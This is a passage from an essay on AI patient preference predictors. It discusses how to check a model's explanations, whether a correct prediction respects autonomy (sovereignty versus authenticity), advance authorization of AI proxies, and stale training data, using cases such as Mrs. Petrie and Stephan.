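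Developers could make the problem worse by training only for accuracy. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. A proxy trained to match people's survey answers might score well while its explanations became less trustworthy. Other training methods reward a model when its explanation lets someone predict how it would answer a changed question, which is closer to what families need.

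*Position* (2026), a paper about making models more consistent, describes a way to check an individual explanation from a model. A tester changes the factor that the explanation presents as decisive and sees whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. If the proxy's explanation for its prediction is Mrs. Petrie's sentence about dependence, her doctors could delete that sentence and run the proxy again. If the predicted probability of refusal stays the same, the sentence was not decisive.

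This is easy when the letter is in the model's prompt. It is much harder with a fine-tuned model, because deleting the letter from the prompt would not remove what the model learned from it in training. Someone would have to retrain the model without the letter or use an experimental method for making it "unlearn" the letter. This is a good reason to prefer designs in which the model reads the patient's words when someone asks the question.

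### Quotations and generated rationales

A quotation from the patient is much easier to check than a reason the model writes. Mrs. Petrie's children can compare a quotation with her letter without knowing anything about language models, but they have no original to compare with a reason the model wrote.

The June 1990 email serves every purpose Earp and colleagues have for it only if the man wrote it, it bears on the present decision, and it influenced the prediction. His family can open his mailbox to confirm that he wrote it, and they can discuss whether it is relevant. They need tests like the ones above to find out whether it influenced the prediction, but this matters only if they intend to rely on the prediction as well. If they set the prediction aside and decide from the email, how the system came to display it doesn't affect its value as evidence.

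Even a genuine quotation can mislead. If the son's question pushed the model toward predicting refusal, it could find a real sentence to support that prediction in his mother's 400,000 words of writing, but it could probably have found one for acceptance too. The system should therefore search for evidence on both sides whatever it predicts, as Marchegiani's retriever does.

### What the reasons are for

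A family needs to know a patient's reasons when the situation differs from the one the patient's known preference covers. The grandfather's relatives know he would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with a 20% chance of full recovery, but not whether he would refuse it if he were awake but unable to speak. He probably would if he dreaded a life without conversation. If he wanted to spare his wife years of caring for him, and she has since died, his reason may no longer apply even to the coma.

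The family could describe the new situation to the predictor and ask again, but the new probability might be inaccurate. As with the two invented accounts of what Mrs. Petrie dreaded, a system can get every known answer right and still be wrong about the next one if its predictions rest on the wrong reason.

Reasons also let other people correct a prediction. Suppose a proxy gives Mrs. Petrie a 35% chance of accepting, and her daughter remembers her saying that she hoped to be less proud when she needed care. If people who would accept are three times as likely to say this as people who would refuse, the remark raises the odds from 0.54 to about 1.6, or a probability of 62%. But if the daughter mentioned the remark when the hospital was collecting information, the proxy may already have counted it, in which case the right figure is still 35%. She can't tell which figure is right unless she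 knows what information the proxy used.

For this purpose, Mrs. Petrie's children need a list of the information used in the prediction, any of her own words that are available, and a way to see how the result changes when they remove or correct an item. The proxy doesn't have to reason as she did to provide these. A population predictor could provide most of them, since its few inputs and their coefficients fit in a short table. A fine-tuned model that produced a fluent paragraph in her style would provide very little of this, even though far more of what it had learned came from her.

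## Whether a correct prediction respects the patient's autonomy

Suppose a proxy could predict perfectly. It predicts, based on Mrs. Petrie's own reasons, that she would refuse the tracheostomy, and everybody knows the prediction is right. Her doctors withhold the operation and she dies. Wilkinson and colleagues divide substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to decide the same way. The prediction answers the question, but the moral claim still needs a defense. The usual defense is that following the prediction respects the patient's autonomy.

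Other people made the decision, relying on a fact about her. She never considered a tracheostomy, so her doctors have not literally carried out her choice, and it would be false to write "patient refused tracheostomy" in her notes. Whether the decision respected her autonomy depends on what makes autonomy valuable.

### Sovereignty and authenticity

Schwan's *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* uses simple cases to separate two concerns. In one, a colleague offers to pick up lunch for Sally and Hugo, who both recently went on a low-carb diet. Sally asks for the salad and Hugo asks for the hoagie, a large sandwich. Even if they have the same deeper commitments, the colleague has reason to bring them different lunches, because each of them gets to decide what to eat. This is *sovereignty*, the sense in which a decision is mine because I made it about something that is mine to control.

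In the other pair of cases, Pat and Chris arrive at a hospital unconscious and in need of blood. Pat has no objection to transfusions, while Chris is a Christian Scientist whose convictions forbid them. Neither has decided anything, yet there is more reason to give blood to Pat than to Chris. The difference is a matter of *authenticity*, the concern that what happens to me should fit my deep commitments, such as my firm beliefs and most important aims.

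An AI proxy could serve authenticity by working out what fits the patient's commitments, but it cannot provide sovereignty. If the colleague had predicted Hugo's answer and bought the hoagie without asking, Hugo would have had the lunch he wanted without choosing it.

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, observes that predicting preferences with AI seems futile to anyone who thinks of autonomy as sovereignty, because a prediction doesn't help the patient become informed, weigh the options and decide. On that view, decisions by human surrogates would be equally futile. Mrs. Petrie's daughter might correctly guess what her mother would choose, but her mother would still not have decided. A patient can exercise sovereignty beforehand by appointing a surrogate, and perhaps by authorizing a predictor.

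Choosing may also be valuable in ways that a correct result does not replace. Huang and Cong, in *Ethical consideration of the limitation of substitute judgement and AI preference predictors*, cite the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who distinguish two kinds of value in deciding for oneself. It is useful because people are generally the best judges of their own interests, and taking part in the decision also has value in itself. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, adds that having the opportunity to choose can matter too. A woman who orders the same dish every week may still mind if the waiter stops bringing her the menu. A good predictor could provide the practical benefit of deciding for oneself, but an unconscious patient loses the value of taking part and of having the opportunity to choose, whoever decides for her.

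Usually nobody has to separate sovereignty from authenticity. According to Schwan, decision-making capacity matters because it indicates that the two probably coincide. A patient who understands her options and can weigh them is likely to choose in line with her commitments, so deferring to her respects both.

Patients who lose capacity do not always lose sovereignty, so respecting it can conflict with respecting authenticity. Schwan describes Dilara, who has moderate dementia and cannot understand even the basics of dialysis. She refuses it, insisting, "I'd like my blood to stay in my body." Schwan thinks this is a real decision about something that is hers to control, so doctors have a reason to respect it, although other reasons may outweigh it. If a proxy correctly predicted that Dilara would have accepted dialysis before her dementia, following the prediction might serve authenticity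 but would override a decision she is making now, whereas Mrs. Petrie is making no decision that a prediction could override.

A single verdict is therefore unlikely to fit every use of predictors. *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor* (Schwan, 2022) distinguishes the worry that any systematic use of a population predictor would violate autonomy from the worry that particular uses would. Schwan thinks that Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler have answered the general worry, but that hospitals still need safeguards for particular cases. On the distinction above, the worrying cases are those in which the patient can still object, may soon be able to decide, or has already left instructions.

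### Consent that nobody gave

Doctors often say that an unconscious patient "would have consented". Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and many doubt that it has any moral weight. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) sets out two objections to it.

One argument is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. Hypothetical consent therefore does not seem to be a kind of consent, just as water that would have been available under other circumstances does not help a thirsty person.

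The other objection is that hypothetical consent doesn't help justify treatment. Suppose the patient would have agreed to a transfusion because she wants to live and to continue with projects she cares about. Those are already reasons to give her blood, so the fact that she would have agreed seems to add nothing.

Enoch answers the second objection by comparing hypothetical consent to solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and for some purposes the best explanation is that it is soluble, whatever its structure. Similarly, a patient might have agreed to the transfusion from fear of death, a sense of duty to her family, or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If it is permissible to treat her in all these cases, and only because she would have agreed, then her hypothetical consent makes the treatment permissible, whatever her reason would have been.

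Enoch answers the first objection by asking why actual consent matters. When it matters because the decision belongs to someone, hypothetical consent is useless. Enoch imagines a daughter who won't pass the salt because she is worried about her parent's health. The parent insists, and it is irrelevant that the parent would have decided otherwise under better conditions. But consent also protects people from treatment that conflicts with their deep commitments, and knowing what they would have agreed to can sometimes protect them just as well. Enoch calls this second concern nonalienation, and Schwan equates it with authenticity.

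Five patients who need a transfusion illustrate the difference:

| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | Does treatment conflict with sovereignty? | Does treatment conflict with authenticity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses because of her faith | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious anxious patient | Refuses because he fears needles | Yes | No |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse because of her faith | No | Yes |
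| Unconscious anxious patient | Would refuse because he fears needles | No | No |
| Unconscious patient with no objection | Would accept | No | No |

Enoch is confident only that doctors may treat the last two patients, and that treating either Christian Scientist is more troubling than treating the anxious patient in the same state. The "No" entries under sovereignty also slightly overstate Enoch's claim, which is that sovereignty no longer seems relevant in the same way once a patient is unconscious.

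The unconscious anxious patient is the important case for an AI proxy. The AI would be correct to predict that he would refuse treatment out of fear, but Enoch thinks doctors may treat him anyway, and Phillips and Wendler take a similar view in their endorsed life approach. The patient may see his fear as something to overcome, whereas the Christian Scientist wants to have her convictions and act on them. Enoch calls treating her against those convictions "an assault on the self". A correct prediction therefore supports authenticity only if the predicted choice reflects something the patient stood by.

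This partly settles how much information a proxy needs about a patient's reasons. It has to distinguish a refusal based on a commitment from one based on fear, but it doesn't have to identify the commitment, because a Jehovah's Witness and a Christian Scientist have the same claim to have their refusals respected.

Enoch also considers a Christian Scientist with a weak will. He is as committed as any other, but faced with death he would give in and ask for a blood transfusion. If he is awake and asks, Enoch thinks doctors should clearly give it to him. If he is unconscious, his commitments count against the transfusion and his hypothetical consent counts in favor. Enoch finds neither answer obviously right and suspects both considerations carry some weight.

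This case is awkward for Earp and colleagues, who want their predictor to set aside choices that come from weakness of will. Setting aside a refusal caused by fear of needles gets a patient useful medicine, but here the same policy would count against giving blood to a man who would have begged for it. It seems wrong to let him die for a principle he would have abandoned at the last moment, so a proxy should report both that he would have accepted blood and that accepting it would have gone against his faith.

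Sometimes failing to ask is a problem even when the person would have agreed. Enoch mentions an example from Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would happily lend a book if asked but would resent someone borrowing it without asking. A patient might likewise resent doctors who decided for her when they could have waited until she woke up. If a decision can safely wait and the patient is likely to regain capacity, even a perfect prediction is not a good reason to decide without her.

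### Annoni's argument

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, denies that a personal predictor can meaningfully respect the autonomy of someone who has lost capacity. Earp and colleagues set out the argument that Annoni attacks:

1. Substituted judgment makes it possible to respect the autonomy of incapacitated patients.
2. Respecting their autonomy means choosing what they would choose.
3. To do that, one has to identify their treatment preferences.
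4. A personal predictor can identify those preferences.
5. Therefore, using a personal predictor makes it possible to respect their autonomy.

Most critics dispute step 4, but Annoni rejects steps 1 and 2. He rejects step 2 because he thinks respecting people's autonomy involves more than delivering the right treatment. He rejects step 1 because he thinks people exercise autonomy by making their own decisions, which an incapacitated patient can no longer do. Earp and colleagues quote him as requiring "explicit, first-person, actual and specific consent".

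Annoni supports this with a case about a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient that may still make a patient feel better. A doctor secretly gives one to a competent patient, reasonably assuming that the patient would prefer this. The patient gets a result they want, but the doctor has deceived them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If acting on an incapacitated patient's values is enough to respect their autonomy, then acting on a competent patient's values is enough too.
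2. In that case, the doctor who secretly gives the placebo respects the patient's autonomy.
3. But deceiving a competent patient in this way does not respect their autonomy.
4. So acting on an incapacitated patient's values is not enough either.

In a blog post, *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni still justifies using predictors on other grounds, arguing that they could honor the patient's unique identity and relieve the emotional and mental burden on surrogates.

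#### The reply and the rejoinder

Earp and colleagues deny assuming steps 1 and 2 of the first argument. They agree that autonomy is more than getting the treatment one prefers, and they never claimed that an unconscious patient still has some autonomy. They claim only that others can respect the patient's former autonomy, and that one way to do so is to choose the treatment that best reflects the patient's former values.

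They respond to the placebo case by arguing that respect takes different forms in different circumstances. A competent patient's current choice has clear priority, and deception undermines that choice even if the placebo fits the patient's values well. When no current choice is possible, the usual order of standards applies. Acting on the patient's values therefore respects autonomy less fully than obtaining consent, but more than relying only on other people's views of what is best.

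They also argue that Annoni's standard would condemn practices that bioethicists accept, such as advance directives, broad consent to future research on donated tissue, repeat prescriptions, and emergency treatment of unconscious patients. In most of these examples, the person made an actual decision, such as signing a directive or donating tissue, though not a specific one about everything that followed. These cases show that consent can be general and given in advance, but they don't show that autonomy can do without any decision by the patient. Emergency treatment involves no such decision, but its benefit to the patient can justify it without any appeal to autonomy.

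In *Autonomy, self-determination and substitute judgement*, Annoni (2025) replied to his commentators to clarify his position and correct what he considered misunderstandings. The article's subtitle still refers to the "limits" of personal predictors. Someone who shares his view could argue, without relying on the placebo, that giving priority to current choices doesn't settle what to do when the patient can't make one. Surrogates who act on an unconscious patient's values are respecting something other than a decision the patient made.

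#### Which steps hold up

Step 2 of the argument about predictors fails, as both sides agree. Hugo's colleague could choose exactly what Hugo would choose and still leave him out of the decision.

The distinction between sovereignty and authenticity explains why the placebo argument also fails. The placebo may fit the patient's values, but it takes away a decision the patient could have made, whereas an unconscious patient has no such decision to lose. Acting on values can therefore count as respect for both patients, even though the deceived one is also wronged in a way the unconscious one is not. Earp and colleagues are right about the case, but their rule that "current choices have priority" does not include this reason.

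The remaining step is step 1, the claim that substituted judgment can respect an incapacitated patient's autonomy. This is true if autonomy includes authenticity, but not if it means only sovereignty. Annoni's "honoring identity" sounds very much like authenticity, and a hospital that accepted his view could buy the same predictor, and train it on the same emails, as a hospital that rejected it. Enoch says that nothing depends on whether we call both authenticity and sovereignty "autonomy".

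However, the choice of description affects how much weight a prediction should carry. Doctors must accept a competent patient's refusal even if it is foolish and will kill her. This rule rests in large part on sovereignty, her right to the final say about her own body. The usual argument for putting substituted judgment above best interests is that, since a competent patient's choice outranks her interests, the choice she would have made should also outrank them once she can no longer decide. But if a prediction serves only authenticity, it lacks the part of a refusal's force that comes from sovereignty. Mrs. Petrie's predicted refusal would still give her doctors a strong reason to withhold the operation, but it would not bind them to do so.

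Authenticity also comes in degrees, which would explain why Brudney gives different weights to the refusals of the two Jehovah's Witnesses whom Moore and colleagues discuss. If both were awake, doctors would have to accept the recent convert's refusal as readily as the devout believer's, because sovereignty does not depend on how settled someone's values are. Once both are unconscious, the convert's predicted refusal deserves less weight because the convert's values are less settled.

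The description also affects which patients a proxy could help. Earp and colleagues base their case on former autonomy, which someone who never had capacity does not have. But Schwan points out that such people can have deep commitments, and imagines Chris as a man with a learning disability who has never been able to make medical decisions but is devoted to his faith. Unlike Earp and colleagues' justification, Annoni's covers him. This is a good reason to talk about identity or authenticity as well as former autonomy, especially since a surrogate following the usual order of standards would skip to his best interests.

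Annoni's other reason, relieving surrogates, is much weaker on its own, because a confident prediction might comfort Mrs. Petrie's children even if it were wrong. The relief that a good predictor brings is a real benefit, but it cannot make up for poor predictions.

### A directive is an act

By writing an advance directive, the patient performs an act, whereas even a perfect prediction is only evidence of what they would choose. Buchanan and Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, say that people mistakenly treat directives as an especially good kind of such evidence, when they are "performative, not merely evidentiary." Similarly, candidates take office because people vote for them, even if a perfect opinion poll could have predicted every vote.

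Funer and Hempeler use this point to rank wishes that patients deliberately expressed, in a directive or in advance care planning, above any prediction. They argue that an expressed wish is direct evidence of a preference the patient actually formed, while a prediction is an inference about what the patient probably prefers. Their moral reason is that an expressed wish, unlike a prediction, is an act of self-determination.

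The reason about evidence holds only when the directive really is the better guide, and it might not be. Suppose that directives of a certain kind match what patients would want in 80% of cases, while a predictor is right in 90%. A patient's directive refuses a treatment, and the predictor says she would accept it. If the errors are independent, and acceptance and refusal were equally likely to begin with, the chance that she would accept is

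(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

If a directive were only evidence of what the patient wants, doctors should treat her. If it is an act, they have a strong reason not to, because she used an authority over her own treatment that the predictor lacks. This moral reason therefore has to justify ranking directives above predictions in the cases where the ranking makes a difference. It also explains what is wrong in Sharadin's palliative care case.

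A patient's decision has authority only over what it covers. If her directive refuses ventilators without mentioning pneumonia, someone has to interpret it, and a prediction could be evidence of what she meant. Doctors would then be using the predictor to apply her decision rather than replace it.

Many expressed wishes are also not acts of instructing or authorizing anyone. When Mrs. Petrie wrote to her sister that she would hate to be dependent, she was doing neither. Her letter may be excellent evidence of her values, but it does not belong with directives at the top of Funer and Hempeler's ranking, even if a system finds and quotes it. If she had told her daughter, "If it comes to that, don't let them operate," that would be closer to a directive than the letter, even with nothing in writing.

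Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when a patient left no usable instructions.

### Working out which preferences to stand by

A patient's preferences can conflict, and part of autonomy is working out which to stand by. Enoch describes this using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their desires. For example, a man may want to avoid needles but also want to be rid of that desire. A desire is more fully his own if he endorses it and it fits with the rest of what he cares about.

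This raises the question of what makes the endorsing desire his own. If he had to endorse it too, he would need another desire to do so, and so on without end. Frankfurt therefore added something like a decision, by which a person commits to one desire and stops there. Enoch is not sure this solves the problem, and notes that it is unclear how it applies to an unconscious patient. She may have a standing commitment she made long ago, but she is not deciding anything now.

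It matters whether an AI proxy finds such a commitment or predicts one. The lifelong Christian Scientist has already decided what to stand by, so a proxy only has to find out what that was. Mrs. Petrie was afraid of surgery, hated dependence and sometimes hoped to become less proud, but she may never have decided which of these should count most if they conflicted. A proxy might correctly predict that after a week's thought she would have put her hatred of dependence first. But that would be the result of thinking she never did, so her children could not truthfully say it was what she stood for.

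If she would have reached that view from values she had, predicting it gives a better basis for the decision than her son's opinion of life in a nursing home. But the prediction is weaker than evidence of a commitment she already had, and a proxy should tell the family which of the two it has.

A living person can still do this thinking, and a prediction may help. Funer and Hempeler describe a "resuscitation decision algorithm" that shows people how often others with similar characteristics would choose CPR if the chance of surviving to leave the hospital were above a given level, such as 30%, so that they can consider whether they agree. They also describe the DiAD app, which simulates future states of health to help people reflect on their goals and record their preferences. If Mrs. Petrie had read that most women like her would refuse a tracheostomy, she might have answered, "Yes, but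 I don't want to be like that." She would have made her own decision, even though the prediction about her was wrong.

Funer and Hempeler warn that AI systems may nudge people toward certain treatments, oversimplify the trade-offs or invent information. The nine reversals in the Singapore workshops show how hard it can be to interpret decisions made with such systems. A person's agreement with a prediction should count as her own act only if she has first seen the case for the other side and had a real chance to say no.

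## Authorizing an AI in advance, and patients who change afterwards

Suppose Hugo, who wanted the hoagie, had told his colleague, "I'm stuck in a meeting, so get me whatever you think I'd like." If the colleague brought him a hoagie, Hugo would not have chosen it himself, but he would have used his authority over his lunch by letting his colleague choose. A person with capacity could hand medical decisions to an AI proxy in the same way, which might supply the sovereignty that a prediction lacks.

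How much it supplies depends on what the person agreed to. "Consenting to a predictor" can mean letting a hospital use one's data, approving particular predictions, or accepting in advance whatever the system predicts later, and agreeing to one of these does not mean agreeing to the others.

### What a signature covers

*Letting a hospital use one's data* is the most limited form of advance authorization. Earp and colleagues want people to indicate beforehand which types of information they would allow a predictor to use. At first, they would use a predictor only if the patient or a surrogate had explicitly consented to each type. If Mrs. Petrie had consented to the use of her emails, privacy would not be an obstacle to training a model on them. But she would not have told anyone to follow the model's predictions.

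*Approving a prediction* goes further. Suppose a system predicts that she would refuse CPR if she had incurable cancer and a few weeks to live, and she reads this, agrees and signs. The result is an ordinary directive, even though software wrote the first draft. People also sign wills that their lawyers wrote. Her decision covers the case described and perhaps very similar ones.

CareDecider's imaginary users accept its later predictions in advance when they appoint it as their healthcare proxy. People who appoint a human surrogate also authorize decisions without knowing what they will be. Mrs. Petrie, for example, could have appointed her daughter without knowing what her daughter would say about a tracheostomy.

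For Annoni, as Marchegiani quotes him, what matters is whether preferences "were directly expressed by the patient through some specific act of self-determination." A prediction the patient has approved meets this standard, but permission to use her data does not. Agreeing in advance to accept later predictions is also a specific act, though it expresses a preference about how to decide, not about tracheostomies. Doctors who acted on the prediction would be following the method Mrs. Petrie chose, but it would still be false to write in her notes that she refused the operation. If the prediction was wrong, she could complain of bad judgment but not of being left out of the decision.

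Authorizing a model differs from authorizing a daughter because the hospital may later replace the model. In Basu's tests, the models' answers differed from one another by more than a patient's stated values typically shifted any one model's answers. A patient who authorized a system in 2026 may therefore not have authorized whatever the hospital runs under the same name in 2031. The hospital could keep a record of the predictions she approved, run the new model on the same cases, and ask her to sign again if the answers change. If she has lost capacity by then, the hospital should go back to the old model or treat the permission as lapsed.

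### Assisted and auto-filled directives

Two proposals try to get the patient's agreement while she can still give it. In *Beyond presumed autonomy*, the critical care doctors Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya (2025) accept Annoni's criticism that personal predictors, as currently designed, do not meaningfully respect autonomy. They propose a "P4-assisted living will", in which a person with capacity formally consents to the use of a personal predictor, then checks that the resulting living will fits her values and her preferences as they develop. Her doctors could later get up-to-date guidance from a system she had endorsed. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya oppose transferring the patient's autonomy to the predictor completely and without checks, which they call "AI paternalism".

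The other idea comes from *Can P4 Support Family Involvement and Best Interests in Surrogate Decision-Making?* (Ballantyne and Style, 2024). The predictor fills in an advance directive, and the person approves or edits each answer, with her family's help if she wants it. The hospital could then delete the predictor, because her doctors would need only the directive.

| | Auto-filled directive | P4-assisted living will |
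|---|---|---|
| What the person endorses | Each answer on the form, after any changes | The use of the predictor, and a living will she has checked |
| What doctors consult later | The document | The document and the predictor |
| What happens in an unforeseen case | Someone has to interpret the document | The predictor gives an answer she never saw, under her general consent |

Suppose Mrs. Petrie had approved 20 answers about CPR, feeding tubes and ventilators, but the form did not mention a tracheostomy. With an auto-filled directive, her children would have to return to substituted judgment, although 20 considered answers would be much better evidence than one sentence in a letter. With an assisted living will, the system would also answer the tracheostomy question, and the family would want to know how far her approval of the other 20 answers supports that one.

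If she approved all *n* predictions that she saw, the highest rate of disapproval that is still reasonably compatible with this record (at the usual 95% level) is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 predictions this comes to about 14%, so even with a perfect record, it is possible that she would have rejected one in seven predictions of the same kind. The figure also assumes that the new case resembles the old ones, but a case nobody foresaw is likely to be unusual.

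Her approvals might also be weaker evidence of her wishes than they appear, because people can persuade themselves to agree with a well-written draft, as some of ACPAgent's users may have done. A developer could ask for her own answer before showing the system's. The developer could also warn her that some drafts contain mistakes, then include a few that contradict what she said earlier. If she approved those too, her other approvals would be very weak evidence of what she wants.

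Daus (2025), in *Personalised patient preference predictors, being-towards-death, and human autonomy*, objects to making directives easier to write. Daus argues that composing one encourages "being-towards-death", the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for living in the awareness that one will die. A person who signs a finished draft may miss this, which is a real loss for someone who would otherwise have written the document. But in the English survey by Spear's team, not wanting to think about it yet was among the most common reasons for having written nothing. Such people would reflect more than they do now if they spent even ten minutes challenging a draft.

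### Wishes about how others decide

Some people care about who makes a decision, or how, as much as about the result. In a case Mainz describes, Adam wanted his estranged mother to have no say. Mainz adds that many patients worry about burdening their families with a hard choice, and that some care more about this than about what the family decides. In one study Mainz cites, roughly 15% of patients would prefer that nobody use a population predictor for them.

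Mainz thinks that using a predictor by default could violate these patients' autonomy as much as choosing a treatment without regard to their wishes. Mainz argues that if 15% of people opposed a treatment, that figure alone would not settle whether everyone should get it by default, so such a figure shouldn't settle whether to use predictors by default either. This comparison is less damaging than it looks. When nobody knows anything about a patient, following a large majority is much what a population predictor does, so its supporters can consistently recommend following the majority on whether to use the predictor too. Mainz has a better case when someone could have asked the patient and didn't.

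Asking whether an unconscious Adam would have accepted a predictor could also lead to a regress. The best way to find out may be to consult the predictor, and the best way to find out whether he would have accepted *that* may be to consult it again. Mainz concedes that people probably care less about each further level. The regress never starts if a person answers one question on a form while they still have capacity: "If I cannot decide, may my doctors use a computer's prediction of what I would want?" Adam could also use the form to exclude his mother.

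A wish for the family to decide may have a cost in accuracy. Count the right treatment as worth 1, and let *d* be the value a person places on having her family decide, whatever they choose. If her family would be right 68% of the time and a proxy 80%, she should prefer her family when

0.68 + d > 0.80

or when d is more than 0.12. She would be accepting 12 more wrong decisions in every 100 in order to keep the matter in the family. There is nothing irrational about this. A mother might reasonably care more that her son can live with the decision than that it is exactly the one she would have made. Researchers could estimate d by raising the accuracy of an imaginary predictor until the person switches to it.

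#### What people say they want

*Deciding on behalf of others* (Frey, Herzog and Hertwig, 2018) reports the largest survey on the subject. In September 2012, interviewers telephoned 2,010 people aged 14 and over in Germany and Switzerland. Half imagined having advanced Alzheimer's disease or being in a coma, without a living will, and the other half imagined a relative in that situation. All respondents then rated six ways of deciding about life-sustaining treatment, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 10 (strong agreement).

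| Who or what should decide | Median rating, imagining oneself as the patient | Median rating, imagining a relative as the patient |
|---|---|---|
| A surrogate the patient chose | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| The family, after discussion | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| The family, by majority vote | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| The next of kin under a legal list | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| What most patients in a similar situation would choose | 2.8 | 3.3 |
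| A doctor | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The statistical rule did very badly with respondents, but this is weak evidence about how people would view a personal predictor. Respondents heard only that the decision would follow the majority of similar patients, not how often this would be right. The rule would also have replaced the family rather than advised it. At the time, language models that could read a patient's emails were still years away.

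Frey and colleagues mention another survey, published in 2016, that found much more support. When the researchers described a population predictor as a way to reduce stress on the person's surrogate, 48% of respondents wanted others to consider its prediction. When they described it as a way to improve the chance of treatment that matched the person's wishes, 55% did. Frey and colleagues point out that the second description implied a gain in accuracy that nobody had demonstrated, so the 55% may be too high. The two surveys need not conflict, since a person can want her family to hear a prediction without wanting it to determine her treatment.

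The people in the 2012 survey also had to give up little or no accuracy to get the methods they preferred. An earlier study by the same team compared four of the methods in 64 families and found them almost equally accurate: 68% for a surrogate the patient chose, 70% for the legal next of kin, 70% for a family discussion and 71% for a vote. Because the differences are so small, it makes sense to let people have the method they prefer. Frey and colleagues accept that opinions might change if a statistical method became substantially more accurate.

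Newer work suggests that surrogates may disagree with a patient's wishes about how decisions should be made. Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, the five who would not use a predictor said they had decided by the patient's best interests rather than by substituted judgment. A major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how others make treatment decisions. If Mrs. Petrie had signed a form permitting the use of a predictor and her son held this view, he might ignore it. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor the presumptive option when the patient is known to have wanted it. Interviews with 26 people can't establish how many families would resist, but anyone who signs such a form would be wise to tell their family as well as the hospital.

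Preferences about who should decide also vary by culture. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a review, reports that most older Korean and Japanese adults in the studies it covers preferred leaving medical decisions to their families over deciding independently, while Western patients leaned toward deciding alone or jointly. If a woman wants her family to decide, a prediction that she would refuse dialysis addresses a choice she wanted to leave to them. The personal predictor proposed in 2024 would also predict preferences about how others decide, but a system trained only on answers about treatments would miss them.

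### Whether the effort belongs in ordinary directives

Requiring advance permission strengthens Mertes's objection that a personal predictor is a "detour" when an ordinary directive would do, because a patient who can authorize a predictor could write down what she wants instead.

Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns for advance care planning have achieved too little. In the 2021 review they cite, Morrison and colleagues also found no evidence that planning influenced medical decisions at the end of life or improved how patients and families rated the care. They found no association between planning and later emergency visits, hospital stays or critical care.

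The reply works better for predictors that need no permission than for those that do, because if too few people complete directives, too few will complete a form authorizing an AI. In the 2012 survey, only 21% of respondents had a living will and only 36% had named a surrogate, although this was the method they rated highest when they imagined themselves as the patient. People often fail to arrange even what they strongly favor, so their support for predictors in a survey would not mean that they would authorize one.

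Whether a predictor would help also depends on why planning has had disappointing results. Directives may fail because they don't fit the patient's situation, in which case a predictor could help by responding to the case at hand. But they may also fail because doctors never find them or ignore them. A stored permission to use a predictor would be just as easy to overlook, and a doctor who ignores a patient's signed refusal is unlikely to act on a prediction that the patient would refuse.

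Funer and Hempeler accept that planning programs have a mixed record. Many have had low uptake, led to little reflection, come at the wrong point in an illness or fitted poorly into hospital routines. They conclude that planning needs better tools, such as central storage for directives and prompts in electronic records for doctors to start the conversation. One review they cite found that web-based programs improved people's knowledge of planning and increased the number who documented their wishes, though another found American planning apps "limited in both quality and scope". They also admit that technology can't do much about the taboo on talking about death.

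Auto-filling might be the best answer to Mertes, because it turns the detour into a way of getting more directives. Correcting a draft takes less effort than filling in an empty form. Earp and colleagues have so far only argued that more people would finish a directive this way, and a trial is needed to test that.

As a cheaper measure, Frey and colleagues suggest that governments could require people to complete a living will or name a surrogate when they get a driver's license or register for health insurance. The same form could include a question about predictors, but a licensing office seems a poor place to authorize software, even if it seems a good place to choose a surrogate. People need no special knowledge to understand what it means to name a sister as their surrogate, but few people waiting for a license could say what they were accepting if they agreed to follow a language model's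 future output.

### Stephan's old posts

Another problem is that a patient who gave permission years ago may have changed since. *Keeping the humans in the loop* (Cordeiro and Kirjanenko, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient, Stephan, who arrives at a hospital with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a diabetic foot ulcer. He is too confused to decide. His doctor, Marta, has started strong antibiotics and is considering amputation. She wonders whether to consult a personal predictor trained on his emails and posts.

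Seventeen years ago, when Stephan learned he had diabetes, he wrote online that he would rather be dead than blind or immobile. Five years ago he became anxious about the tone of online discussion and stopped communicating online altogether. He confided instead in Emily, his support worker, who told him about advances in eye treatment and prosthetics. Two years ago his first grandchild, Anya, was born, and he found new purpose and joy.

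Stephan changed his mind while he had capacity, as any competent person may. His latest view therefore counts, and nobody has to choose between an earlier Stephan and a later one. His old posts are out of date. They are dangerous because the model has no newer evidence to weigh against them, whereas Emily has five years of conversations.

Developers might try to solve this by giving older texts less weight. For example, they could halve a text's weight for every five years of its age, so that a text t years old has a weight of 0.5^(t/5).

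| | Weight of the posts after the diagnosis | Weight of his last emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day he stopped writing | 0.19 | 1 | 1 to 5.3 |
| Today | 0.095 | 0.5 | 1 to 5.3 |

Every weight has halved, so their ratios are unchanged. A system that weighs his texts against one another would therefore make the same prediction today as on the day he went offline, with the same confidence. Things may have changed since then, so it would be better for the system to report that its evidence ends five years ago. Marchegiani's retriever, which puts a date beside each quotation, would at least let Marta notice that gap.

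If Stephan had authorized a predictor six years ago, Marta would be in a worse position, because she would have a signed instruction to follow a model that contains nothing about Anya. The regular checking that Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya propose would help. An authorization could expire if the person doesn't renew it or if the supply of data stops. People forget to renew things, but Marta could still use the prediction as evidence after the authorization expired.

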